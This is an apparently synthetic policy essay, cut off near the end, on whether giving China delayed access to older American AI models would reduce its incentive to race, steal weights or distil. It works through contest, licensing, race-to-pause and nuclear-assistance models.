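# Whether Guaranteed Second Place in AI Reduces a Rival State's Incentive to Race or Steal

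## What would the rival be offered, and when is the offer worth anything?

Lagged sharing is a proposed arrangement between two states competing in artificial intelligence (AI). The leader, the state with the best models, promises to give the follower its older models after a set delay, called the lag. As long as the leader keeps its word, the follower can never be further behind than the lag, so the promise sets a floor, the worst position the follower can end up in. In late 2026, the leader would be the United States and the follower China. No state has made such an offer for AI models, and American policy currently opposes sharing them.

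An AI model of the kind at issue is in practice a very large set of numbers, called weights, that its developer produces through training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. A developer can also keep the weights and sell access to the model through an API, which lets customers send requests over the internet and get back answers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from models like Claude and GPT, which their makers offer only through an API. The frontier model is the most capable model in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Lagged sharing is designed to give the follower a former frontier model, not the current one.

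In return, the leader would hope for less racing and less theft. Racing means spending on one's own AI development to catch or pass the other state, at the expense of caution. Theft mainly means stealing model weights. The leader might also want an end to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies do this even though American companies forbid it.

A guaranteed second place could satisfy a rival, or it could help the rival keep chasing first place. On the first view, a state races because of the stakes, the difference in value to it between finishing first and finishing second. The stakes are high because the loser may face a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others. The guarantee makes losing less bad, so the rival has less reason to hurry or steal. On the second view, the rival uses the older models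 it receives in its own research and keeps chasing the newest ones, because it still fears being second or because it wants the status of being first (the rank that other states recognise, valued apart from wealth and security). Either effect requires the offer to give the rival something it does not already have, and many versions of the offer would not do so.

### What the leader could put on the table

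The simplest version counts the lag from the leader's newest model, but the parties must still decide whether to count from the model's completion or its release. If an American company finishes a model and keeps it in-house for three months before release, a six-month lag counted from completion ends three months after release. Counting from completion is better for the follower, but it works only if the leader discloses that it has unreleased models.

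The leader could instead peg the shared level to what the follower can already build. This is more cautious, since the leader hands over little or nothing new, but it removes the floor. If the follower's programme stalls, the pegged level stalls too, while the leader moves on. The peg also requires an estimate of what the follower can build. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic computing power, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States (smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese developers). The paper is about whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, but the division matters for a peg too. A peg to total capability would reward distillation, because the more a Chinese company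 copied, the better the models it would receive. A peg to homegrown capability alone would offer Chinese companies less than they already have.

The leader could share its models unconditionally, or it could keep the right to stop after bad behaviour, for instance if it caught the follower stealing weights. A conditional promise gives the leader something to withhold, but it also makes the floor depend on the leader's judgement of what counts as bad behaviour. Both versions face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself. The leader might stop sharing once its lead had become large enough to be decisive, and the follower might take the models and race anyway. A follower that doubts the promise has good reason to keep up its hedging investment, the money it spends on a domestic alternative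 in case foreign access ends.

How much the follower needs to hedge depends partly on whether the leader hands over weights or only provides the models as a service. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A private transfer to a foreign government would be much the same, because the leader could withhold later models but could not take back weights it had already delivered. If the leader provides only a service, it keeps the weights, can monitor how the follower uses the model, and can cut off access at any time.

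An episode in June 2026 suggests how fast that can happen. The American company Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a Tuesday. By the end of the week it had taken both offline to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The directive concerned the newest models and foreigners in general, so it is no precedent for how Washington would treat older models promised to China, but Beijing would remember it when weighing an offer of access through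 a service.

### The lag has to be shorter than the follower's own gap

Suppose that the leader's best model at time *t* has capability *F*(*t*), which rises over time, and that the follower on its own is *G* months behind. The follower then has *F*(*t* − *G*). Sharing with a lag of *L* months gives it *F*(*t* − *L*) as well. It will use whichever is better, so its distance behind the leader becomes the smaller of *G* and *L*, and its gain in months is

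gain = *G* − *L* if *L* is less than *G*, and zero otherwise.

A state eight months behind that accepts a twelve-month lag will receive models that it overtook four months ago. It would gain nothing from them while its gap stays at eight months. The offer would become useful if the state's own programme ran into trouble and the gap grew past twelve months, so an offer with a long lag can still serve as insurance. That is much less than people usually mean by guaranteed second place.

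Using one number for *G* is a simplification. A follower can be far behind in one field and close in another, so the same lag can be useful in the first but not in the second.

### How far behind China is

The best-known official figure, eight months, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

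CAISI borrows its method from school testing, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties at once to a table of results, giving equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and the best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

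DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI attributes the difference between that figure and its own to the choice of tests. It committed to its set of tests, some of which are not public, before seeing results. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 97 percent against 100. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78.

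Later Chinese models came closer to American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with an American model from December 2025, a gap of six months. On cyber tasks, it matched GLM-5.2 with a model from February, a gap of about four months. A five-month lag would therefore have given China a small gain overall and none in cyber. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own capabilities index, puts the average Chinese delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

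The shortest recent estimate is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the first publicly available proprietary model to score at least as high on an index that allows comparison over time. The proprietary model was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days old on 3 December.

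Some of the difference between the eight-month and three-month estimates must be real progress, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out half a year after V4 Pro. But a good part of it probably comes from how the gap was measured. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, a difference of about four months for the same models.

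The measured time gap also depends on the method. Models are released at intervals, so a follower's score rarely matches any of the leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the follower can be compared with the leader's next model above, the next one below, or a smooth line through all of them, and that the first understates the gap while the second overstates it. Raschka's rule uses a model at or above the follower's score, which tends to make the gap look shorter. CAISI fits trend lines.

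Several other published figures measure different gaps. Epoch AI also reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports 4.4, but both compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cyber capabilities. The gap of "around 3 percent" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) is a difference in performance and cannot be converted directly into months.

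All the estimates in months are based mainly on released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies, the true gap is wider than any of these estimates. With that caveat, three to eight months seems a fair range for 2026. The table applies the condition to that range and adds Epoch AI's widest gap for comparison.

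| Follower's own gap | Gain from a 3-month lag | Gain from a 6-month lag | Gain from a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, December 2026) | none | none | none |
| 6 months (CAISI, July 2026) | 3 months | none | none |
| 8 months (CAISI, May 2026) | 5 months | 2 months | none |
| 14 months (widest since 2023, Epoch AI) | 11 months | 8 months | 2 months |

The best American open-weight models already trail the frontier by about six months, though not by design. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo for anyone to download. By Raschka's measure, Ergo led the American open-weight models and matched the frontier of 175 days earlier. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was already about three months ahead of it. Ergo is an imperfect stand-in because it is not a retired frontier model, but an American promise of six-month-old models would at that moment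 have offered China models of about Ergo's overall level.

### Restrictions change the value of the offer

The gap also depends on what the leader does to widen it. In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres, wherever located, that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, restricts access to computing power but not to the models themselves.

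It may be having an effect, together with the American companies' own defences against distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expected to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

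A longer interval between releases matters because the follower's gap grows every day until its next model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. If Moonshot's next major model comes six months later, and no other Chinese company does better in the meantime, the gap will have reached about eight months by then. After a year it will have reached about fourteen months, and even an offer with a twelve-month lag would be worth something. The leader can therefore raise the value of its offer without improving the terms, by making it harder for the follower to do without the offer.

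Beijing also has leverage, because it could restrict access to Chinese models. Chinese companies have so far published the weights of many of their best models, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. If Beijing restricted access, Washington would have much less to measure. It would have to rely on whatever Chinese companies chose to show if it wanted to choose a lag just short of China's own gap or peg its offer to what China can build.

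## Does making second place safer weaken the reason to race?

Suppose the leader promises a lag short enough to be worth something to the follower, and the follower believes it. If the follower is racing because of the stakes, it should now race less. A small contest model gives an idea of how large the effect could be.

### A contest with a better consolation prize

The follower spends effort *e* on its AI programme and the leader spends *E*. The follower finishes first with probability *e*/(*e* + *E*), so equal efforts give even odds. First place is worth *V* to the follower and second place is worth *L* (a value here, not the lag of the previous section). Each unit of effort costs *c*. The follower's expected return is

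*L* + (*V* − *L*) × *e*/(*e* + *E*) − *ce*.

More effort raises the chance of winning, but by less and less. The follower does best to stop where one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when (*V* − *L*)*E*/(*e* + *E*)² = *c*. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = √(*E*(*V* − *L*)/*c*) − *E*,

or zero if the result is negative. The value of first place matters only through *V* − *L*, the stakes.

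Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place nothing, the leader exerts 25 units of effort, and each unit of effort lowers the follower's payoff by 1. The follower's best effort is √2500 − 25, or 25, which gives it a 50 percent chance of winning. If a guaranteed floor raises the value of second place to 36, the gain from winning falls to 64 and the follower's best effort falls to √1600 − 25, or 15. Its chance of winning drops to 37.5 percent, but it is better off because its expected payoff, net of effort, rises from 25 to 45. The follower still races, and the floor would have to be worth 75 to bring its effort down to zero against the same leader.

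The leader's stakes probably fall as well, because a leader that has promised to hand over its models can no longer win a lead longer than the lag. If its stakes also fall to 64 and each side adjusts to the other, both settle at an effort of 16, a quarter of the stakes. If its stakes stay at 100, the follower settles at about 15 and the leader at about 24. Total effort, which was 50 before the offer, falls to 32 in the first case but only to 39 in the second, so much of the benefit depends on the leader believing that its own prize has shrunk.

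The 36 needs careful reading because older models would help the follower's economy during the race whether it later won or lost, which adds the same amount to *V* and *L*. If this benefit is worth 10, first place becomes worth 110 and second place 10, so the stakes are still 100 and the follower still spends 25. The offer reduces the follower's effort only to the extent that it is worth more to a loser than to a winner. For lagged sharing that difference could be large, since a winner would have little use for its rival's old models, but it is smaller than the offer's full value.

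The model assumes that the leader keeps its promise, that the older AI models do not make the follower's research cheaper, and that both sides start level. The last assumption matters a great deal. The model also leaves out status, and it measures effort but not caution, so it does not distinguish a state that spends heavily and carefully from one that cuts corners.

Better security for model weights should raise the stakes for both sides, whereas a floor lowers them. If the loser of a race can steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less because the lead will not last, and losing is less bad because the loser will soon have the same model. Poor security therefore acts as a floor, although nobody has promised it, and securing the weights removes it. In the numbers above, easy theft might mean stakes of 64 and efforts of 16, and perfect security would then raise them to 100 and 25. This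 side effect is possible but has not been demonstrated, and it is hardly a reason to leave weights unguarded. But it suggests pairing the two policies, since a leader that secured its newest weights and shared its older ones might leave the stakes about where they were.

### Licensing a competitor so that it stops inventing

Economists have long studied a commercial version of the offer, in which a firm licenses its technology to a competitor. *Horizontal Licensing*, a student thesis (Hasson, 2004), reports that nearly 60 percent of semiconductor firms did this voluntarily in the early 2000s.

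*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) provides part of the explanation. It compares what an outsider and a monopolist gain from inventing a cheaper way to make a product. If the invention is so good that its owner can charge the full monopoly price, an outsider who earned nothing from the product before gains the entire monopoly profit, *P*′. A monopolist that already earned *P* gains only *P*′ − *P*, because the new profit replaces the old. Economists call this the replacement effect. The subtraction is the same as *V* − *L* in the contest. A follower with a comfortable second place resembles the monopolist because it already has something, so first place adds less.

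Arrow's result applies to a monopolist that is safe from new entrants. He treats a firm as closer to competitive if its monopoly is only temporary because others may enter with their own inventions. By the same reasoning, a second place that the follower could lose at any time would do little to reduce its incentive to race.

Arrow expects insurance against failing to develop a new product to greatly weaken the incentive to succeed, just as fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires. He saw this as a drawback and one reason why markets insure inventors so poorly, but a leader offering a floor wants this effect. He notes that insurers reduce the problem by covering only part of the loss. Lengthening the lag would similarly leave the follower with more of the loss from coming second, and so with more reason to race.

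Gallini's *Deterrence by market sharing* (1984) applies this kind of reasoning to licensing. In Hasson's summary, an established firm licenses its patented technology to a newcomer to dissuade it from starting its own research. The established firm gives up some of its market, but it keeps the rest and avoids facing a better technology than its own. This is the closest thing in economics to a proof that sharing can persuade a rival to hold back.

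Gallini's argument applies only partly to rival states. Her newcomer wants profit, which a share of the market provides, but a state that wants to be first for its security may not accept a share. The newcomer also gets the technology the established firm is using, whereas lagged sharing gives the follower a model the leader has already surpassed, so the follower still has something better to aim for.

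The timing of a licence also matters. *R&D阻止交渉とR&D競争* (常廣, 2021, in Japanese) contrasts Gallini's licence, which covers existing technology and comes before the research, with the licence in a paper Salant published the same year as Gallini's. Salant's licence covers new technology, comes after the research, and can encourage the newcomer to do more research. The first model a leader handed over would resemble Gallini's case. Each later model would be technology that did not exist when the leader made its promise, so Gallini's result gives less assurance about those models.

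The leader has its own reason to hesitate, because a licensee may later become a competitor, which *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1995) calls the boomerang effect. Choi examines a common remedy, the grant-back clause, which requires the licensee to license its improvements back to the licensor. A similar clause for AI would require the follower to share whatever it built on the leader's older models. The follower would then gain less from improving them, though a government could hide an improved model far more easily than a firm can hide a product it sells.

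### A floor can bring a discouraged follower back

The contest model gave neither side a head start. We can add one by counting the leader's past work as part of its effort. If *X* is the leader's past and current effort combined, the follower wins with probability *e*/(*e* + *X*), and its best effort is √(*X*(*V* − *L*)/*c*) − *X*. With *c* = 1, this is highest when *X* is a quarter of the stakes, *V* − *L*, and falls to zero when *X* equals the stakes.

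| What the follower is up against (*X*) | Its effort with no floor (stakes 100) | Its effort with a floor of 36 (stakes 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 16 |
| 25 | 25 | 15 |
| 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 64 | 16 | 0 |
| 81 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The floor lowers effort in every row but the last. But an offer with a short lag also moves the follower up the table, because the models it receives cancel part of the leader's head start. If a follower has given up against a head start of 100 and the shared models cut this to 36, its effort will rise from zero to 12, even though the offer also lowers its stakes. If a closer follower faces a head start of 25 and the models cut this to 16, its effort falls from 25 to 16, because the lower stakes matter more than the narrower gap.

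Models of patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention, produce similar results. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists Fudenberg and others (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1987) among the early studies of leapfrogging and of followers who become discouraged. In the 1983 model, a firm that falls even slightly behind may drop out at once if it has no way to leapfrog, since both sides can see who will win. In Harris and Vickers's model, where progress is uncertain, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes.

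Philippe Aghion and co-authors later built models of step-by-step innovation, in which a firm must match its rival's technology before it can overtake. Firms that are level have the strongest reason to innovate, because one step forward frees them from competing on equal terms. In a 2001 version by Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, a little imitation almost always speeds up growth because firms are level more often, while too much slows it. Sharing technology after a delay is a form of permitted imitation, so a leader who wants less innovation from the race has reason to be wary of it.

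By contrast, *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) found that the possibility of licensing encourages research when two firms start with similar costs but discourages it when their costs are far apart, because a firm with much higher costs can take a licence instead of spending money to catch up. The results probably differ because they assume different goals for the follower. A licence can replace research for a follower that wants good technology to use, especially if it is far behind, whereas older technology helps a follower that wants the prize for being first to keep competing for it. A state may well have both goals, for different parts of its economy and its armed forces.

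In some models of races between states, being far behind can also lead a state to hold back. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that an actor that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk of disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is not very capable holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing AI models with the follower would bring it closer to catching up.

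In 2026 China is three to eight months behind and still competing, so it does not seem discouraged. The contest model predicts that a floor would reduce such a follower's effort, as in the upper rows of the table. At today's gap, access to models after a twelve-month lag would serve only as insurance, lowering the stakes without bringing China any closer to first. The difficulty would come if the gap grew past twelve months, because the older models would then start to help China just when it might otherwise have given up.

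### Sharing only if the follower stops

So far, the follower has kept the floor however hard it raced. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a conditional pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue the most powerful kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not build weapons. In the model, each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower does its own research or the leader stops sharing, both go back to racing.

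In the contest model without the head start, a floor reduces the follower's effort more if the follower can get it only by staying out of the race. With no offer, the follower puts in 25 of effort and expects to gain 25 after subtracting that effort. If it must stay out to get a floor worth 36, it does better to accept, and its effort falls to zero. The same floor without the condition left its effort at 15. A conditional floor needs to be worth only a little more than 25 to end the follower's effort, compared with 75 for an unconditional one.

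A follower that accepted the floor but kept racing in secret would have an expected payoff of 45, more than it would get by keeping the bargain, so it has an incentive to cheat. Stafford and Trager find that a pact can sometimes survive without perfect monitoring, because secret research still costs money and may cause accidents. In the simple contest, however, only detection deters cheating, so the case for a conditional offer depends on how well the leader can monitor the follower.

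Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is very close would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is very far ahead has little to fear from the follower and so little reason to share. This kind of bargain is therefore easiest to strike with a follower that is behind but still a threat, which fairly describes China at present. Stafford and Trager also find that some followers will race from any distance, because ordinary advances in AI are worth the investment whoever finishes first. This seems more likely for a country whose companies sell models that are not the best in the world, and it weakens the hope that a follower would give up if left alone.

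### When the race itself is dangerous

The contest's numbers leave out the danger that racing ends in disaster for both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that danger and examines when two states would each find it in their own interest to pause developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work.

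Each state either races or pauses. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone, a figure based on surveys of experts. If a state that pauses wins, there is no such risk. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A catastrophe harms each state by *C*, which can be greater than 1. A floor makes losing less bad, so it lowers *W*.

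The chance of winning depends on the capability gap Δ and on a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^*B*, where *B* = 0.15/σ. When σ is 0.1, that makes its odds about four and a half times as good. The follower will join a pause by the leader if

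*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1.

Because *W* multiplies the first term, the follower is willing to pause at a lower cost of catastrophe when the winner's advantage is smaller. Roussel and colleagues compare *W* = 1, where the winner takes everything, with *W* = 0.7, and find more room for a mutual pause at 0.7. The table applies their formulas to one case, with Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, in which the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

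| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Outcome when *W* = 1 | Outcome when *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.65 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.65 to 1.35 | Both race | Only the follower races |
| 1.35 to 2.2 | Only the follower races | Only the follower races |
| 2.2 to 3.6 | Only the follower races | Both pause |
| Above 3.6 | Both pause | Both pause |

A *C* of 1 means that catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. With the smaller winner's advantage, both states pause once they put *C* above 2.2, down from 3.6, which supports the offer. But the follower still races in three of the five bands on the right. Roussel and colleagues call the case where it races alone "Subversion". The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake. When *C* is between 0.65 and 1.35, lowering *W* slows the leader, but the follower keeps racing.

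That result comes from giving both states the same *W*. If the floor protected only the follower and left the leader's payoffs unchanged, the leader would still pause against a racing follower only once *C* reached 1.35, and the follower's threshold would still drop to 2.2. The offer would then shrink the range of *C* in which the follower races alone, without extending its lower end.

Being further behind makes the follower readier to race, the opposite of its effect in patent races. At *W* = 1, the follower joins a pause once *C* reaches about 1.6 if the two states are level, but only at 3.6 if it is as far behind as in the table. This is because racing has no upfront cost in this model. Its only downside is the extra risk of catastrophe, and the follower's recklessness causes a catastrophe only if the follower wins. A state with a slim chance of winning therefore takes on little risk by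 trying. Shared models that narrowed the gap would make the follower more willing to pause. Training frontier AI is in fact very expensive, so a distant follower is probably less eager to race than the model implies. The paper also acknowledges that its game is one-shot, ending when one state succeeds, and that including a third option, carrying on with more attention to safety, would be more realistic.

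Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their development speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

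The paper concentrates on two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms go at full speed forever. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up, while the firm in front may race on for a while before waiting for safety research or its rival to draw level. Once the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety research, they hold back together and then advance at its speed. Which pattern can last depends on how dangerous racing is, which the paper summarises in a single number, the effective hazard. Racing is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour, when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Pacing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, and either pattern can be an equilibrium between those values.

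With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. The leader waits if it expects its rival to slow down after catching up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races at once, because that earns it 0.3448 for each unit of current profit, about 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 it would earn by waiting until the firms are level.

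In this model, the follower always races until it catches up with the leader, because development has no direct cost and only the firm in front adds to the danger. Slowing down would also make the leader less willing to wait. The assumption that development is free is plainly wrong for states, and in the contest model the cost of effort held the follower back. The players here are profit-maximising firms, though the authors think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

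Softening the rivalry does not help in this model either. When the hazard is the same at any distance ahead of safety, reducing the harm a firm suffers from its rival's progress, so that β falls from 1 to 0.5, raises the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Racing then has to be more dangerous before pacing becomes possible. These firms race because capability is profitable, and it is more profitable for both when each harms the other less. Guaranteeing second place addresses the fear of losing, but it would do little about a race that both sides run for the profits along the way.

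The paper also analyses the delay between finishing a model internally and deploying it, which is different from a delay before sharing it with a rival. A longer deployment delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can race in secret until it deploys its new model. With *g* = ½, a six-month delay would let the firm build a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before anyone noticed. A sharing agreement that counts its lag from a model's completion would require disclosing when the model was finished, and that disclosure would therefore also make pacing easier to sustain.

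Fudenberg and Koh do not consider sharing, but their pacing equilibrium suggests what it might do. Sharing older models would shorten the leader's wait for its rival to catch up, making waiting more attractive. But joint restraint begins only once the two are level, and a follower that relied only on models shared at a fixed lag would never draw level. In this equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races at full speed.

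## Do shared models speed up the rival's own research?

In the contest model so far, the cost of the follower's research is fixed. This simplification is probably wrong, because developers now use AI models to build AI models. A shared AI model can replace some of the follower's own research, which weakens its incentive to race, but it can also aid that research, which strengthens the incentive.

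Shared models substitute for domestic ones when users just need a good model. A hospital that wants help reading scans, or a ministry that wants documents translated, can use a six-month-old American model almost as well as the newest one. If enough users do this, Chinese developers lose customers and Beijing has less reason to pay for a domestic equivalent.

A laboratory can instead use the same model to help develop the follower's next one. The model can write and debug the training software. It can generate training data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, which amounts to distillation with the leader's permission. Working as an agent, it can launch many small training runs, read the results and suggest what to try next. Anyone who holds the weights can also see the model's size and internal design, though not the data or the full method used to train it.

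A leader that hands over model weights cannot control whether the rival uses them for AI research or other work. A leader that only offers the model as a service can forbid AI research and monitor for it, but violations are hard to detect because an engineer debugging a training run sends much the same requests as one debugging a payroll system.

### When cheaper research cancels the floor

Take the follower in the contest model again, facing a leader that exerts 25 units of effort. Without an offer its best effort was 25, and a floor worth 36 brought that down to 15. Now suppose the received models also cut the cost of each unit of research from 1 to 0.64. The follower's best effort becomes

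√(25 × 64/0.64) − 25 = 25.

The rival is back to the pace it would keep with no offer, but it spends only 16 (0.64 × 25) instead of 25, a cut of more than a third. Its expected payoff after costs is 52, compared with 45 from the floor alone and 25 from no offer. It will therefore accept, and the leader cannot tell from its acceptance whether it intends to slow down.

The follower's effort depends on the ratio of the stakes to the cost of research, (*V* − *L*)/*c*. Against a given leader, effort falls only if the stakes shrink by a larger percentage than the cost. In the example both shrink by 36 percent, so the ratio stays the same. The table varies the cost and keeps the floor at 36 in every row but the first.

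| Offer | Cost per unit of research | Follower's effort | Follower's spending | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Floor of 36 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 38% |
| Floor of 36 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 44% |
| Floor of 36 | 0.64 | 25 | 16 | 50% |
| Floor of 36 | 0.5 | 32 | 16 | 56% |
| Floor of 36 | 0.36 | 42 | 15 | 63% |

Once the floor is in place, the follower's spending barely changes while its effort nearly triples. An intelligence agency that looked only at the follower's budget would conclude that the offer worked in every row, including the two where the follower moves faster than before.

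The leader will adjust as well. If its stakes are still 100 and the follower's cost has fallen to 0.64, both sides settle at 25, the same as before the offer. If the leader's stakes have also fallen to 64, the follower settles at about 24 and the leader at about 15, so the follower is more likely to win. That last result overstates the danger, because the example starts both sides level, while a real leader would do its research with newer models than the ones it gave away.

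A shared model speeds up the follower's research only if it is better than what the follower's laboratories already use. This is a problem for the leader, because any lag short enough to give the follower an immediate gain is also short enough to help its researchers. The leader could avoid this only with an offer that served purely as insurance, with no immediate gain for the follower.

### Would the follower let the leader do the work?

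A more hopeful view is that a state with access to good research tools would stop building its own. A policy idea from 2026 applies this reasoning to companies. It would require a company to offer its competitors' researchers any model it starts using internally. At present, a model that is very good at AI research helps its owner in every field, because the owner can use it to build better models for science, medicine or anything else. If competitors had it too, that advantage would disappear. Each company would do better to let another pay for the next research model and to spend its own money on something it could keep to itself, such as unusual training data. Leading in automated AI research would be less profitable, so companies might slow down without being ordered to.

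The argument has limits even among companies. Models that write code earn a great deal from ordinary customers, so companies would keep improving them anyway. Access to shared models would also help lagging companies compete again, which would probably speed up progress at first.

The argument carries over rather poorly to states. The rule for companies removes the advantage of being first because it covers current models and binds everyone. Under lagged sharing, the leader keeps its best model to itself for the whole lag, so it keeps most of its reason to build it. Only the follower can free-ride. Suppose it is eight months behind and the lag is six. It could close its own programme and stay six months behind for as long as the leader kept its word, but it could never get closer than that. The bargain therefore suits a state that is content to stay six months behind, while one that wants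 to catch up will take the models and keep its researchers.

Free-riding also redirects more money than it saves. The company in the argument spends on data what it saved on research models. A government that no longer had to fund a coding model could likewise buy more chips or pay for military applications. In the contest model, this lowers the cost of racing without reducing the stakes.

China may already be free-riding on American AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he reasons that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. This is his judgement rather than a measurement,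 but it fits the channels that tilmanr and Schaeffer list, from distillation to smuggled chips.

If Kokotajlo is right, the follower's pace depends heavily on the leader's, and official sharing would partly replace help that China already gets. Sharing would then speed up China's research less than the cost example suggests. But it would also mean that China has kept racing while benefiting from American progress, which gives little support to the idea that access makes a follower stop.

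Kokotajlo's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, involves much more sharing than a lagged offer. Companies would publish what happens in their frontier training data centres, including model designs and training methods, and he expects this to let other countries catch up. He wants this only alongside a verified agreement between the United States and China that prohibits rapid progress through automated AI research. In his plan, the prohibition slows the race, and the openness, which would do little to slow anyone by itself, makes the prohibition easier to enforce.

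### What nuclear help did for the states that received it

Nobody has measured how shared AI models affect a state's research programme, but political scientists have spent years studying a similar problem, whether foreign nuclear help makes a state more likely to build the bomb.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied what he calls sensitive assistance, which means help designing a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. It excludes ordinary reactors. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and include twelve recipients. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had the bomb by the end of the period.

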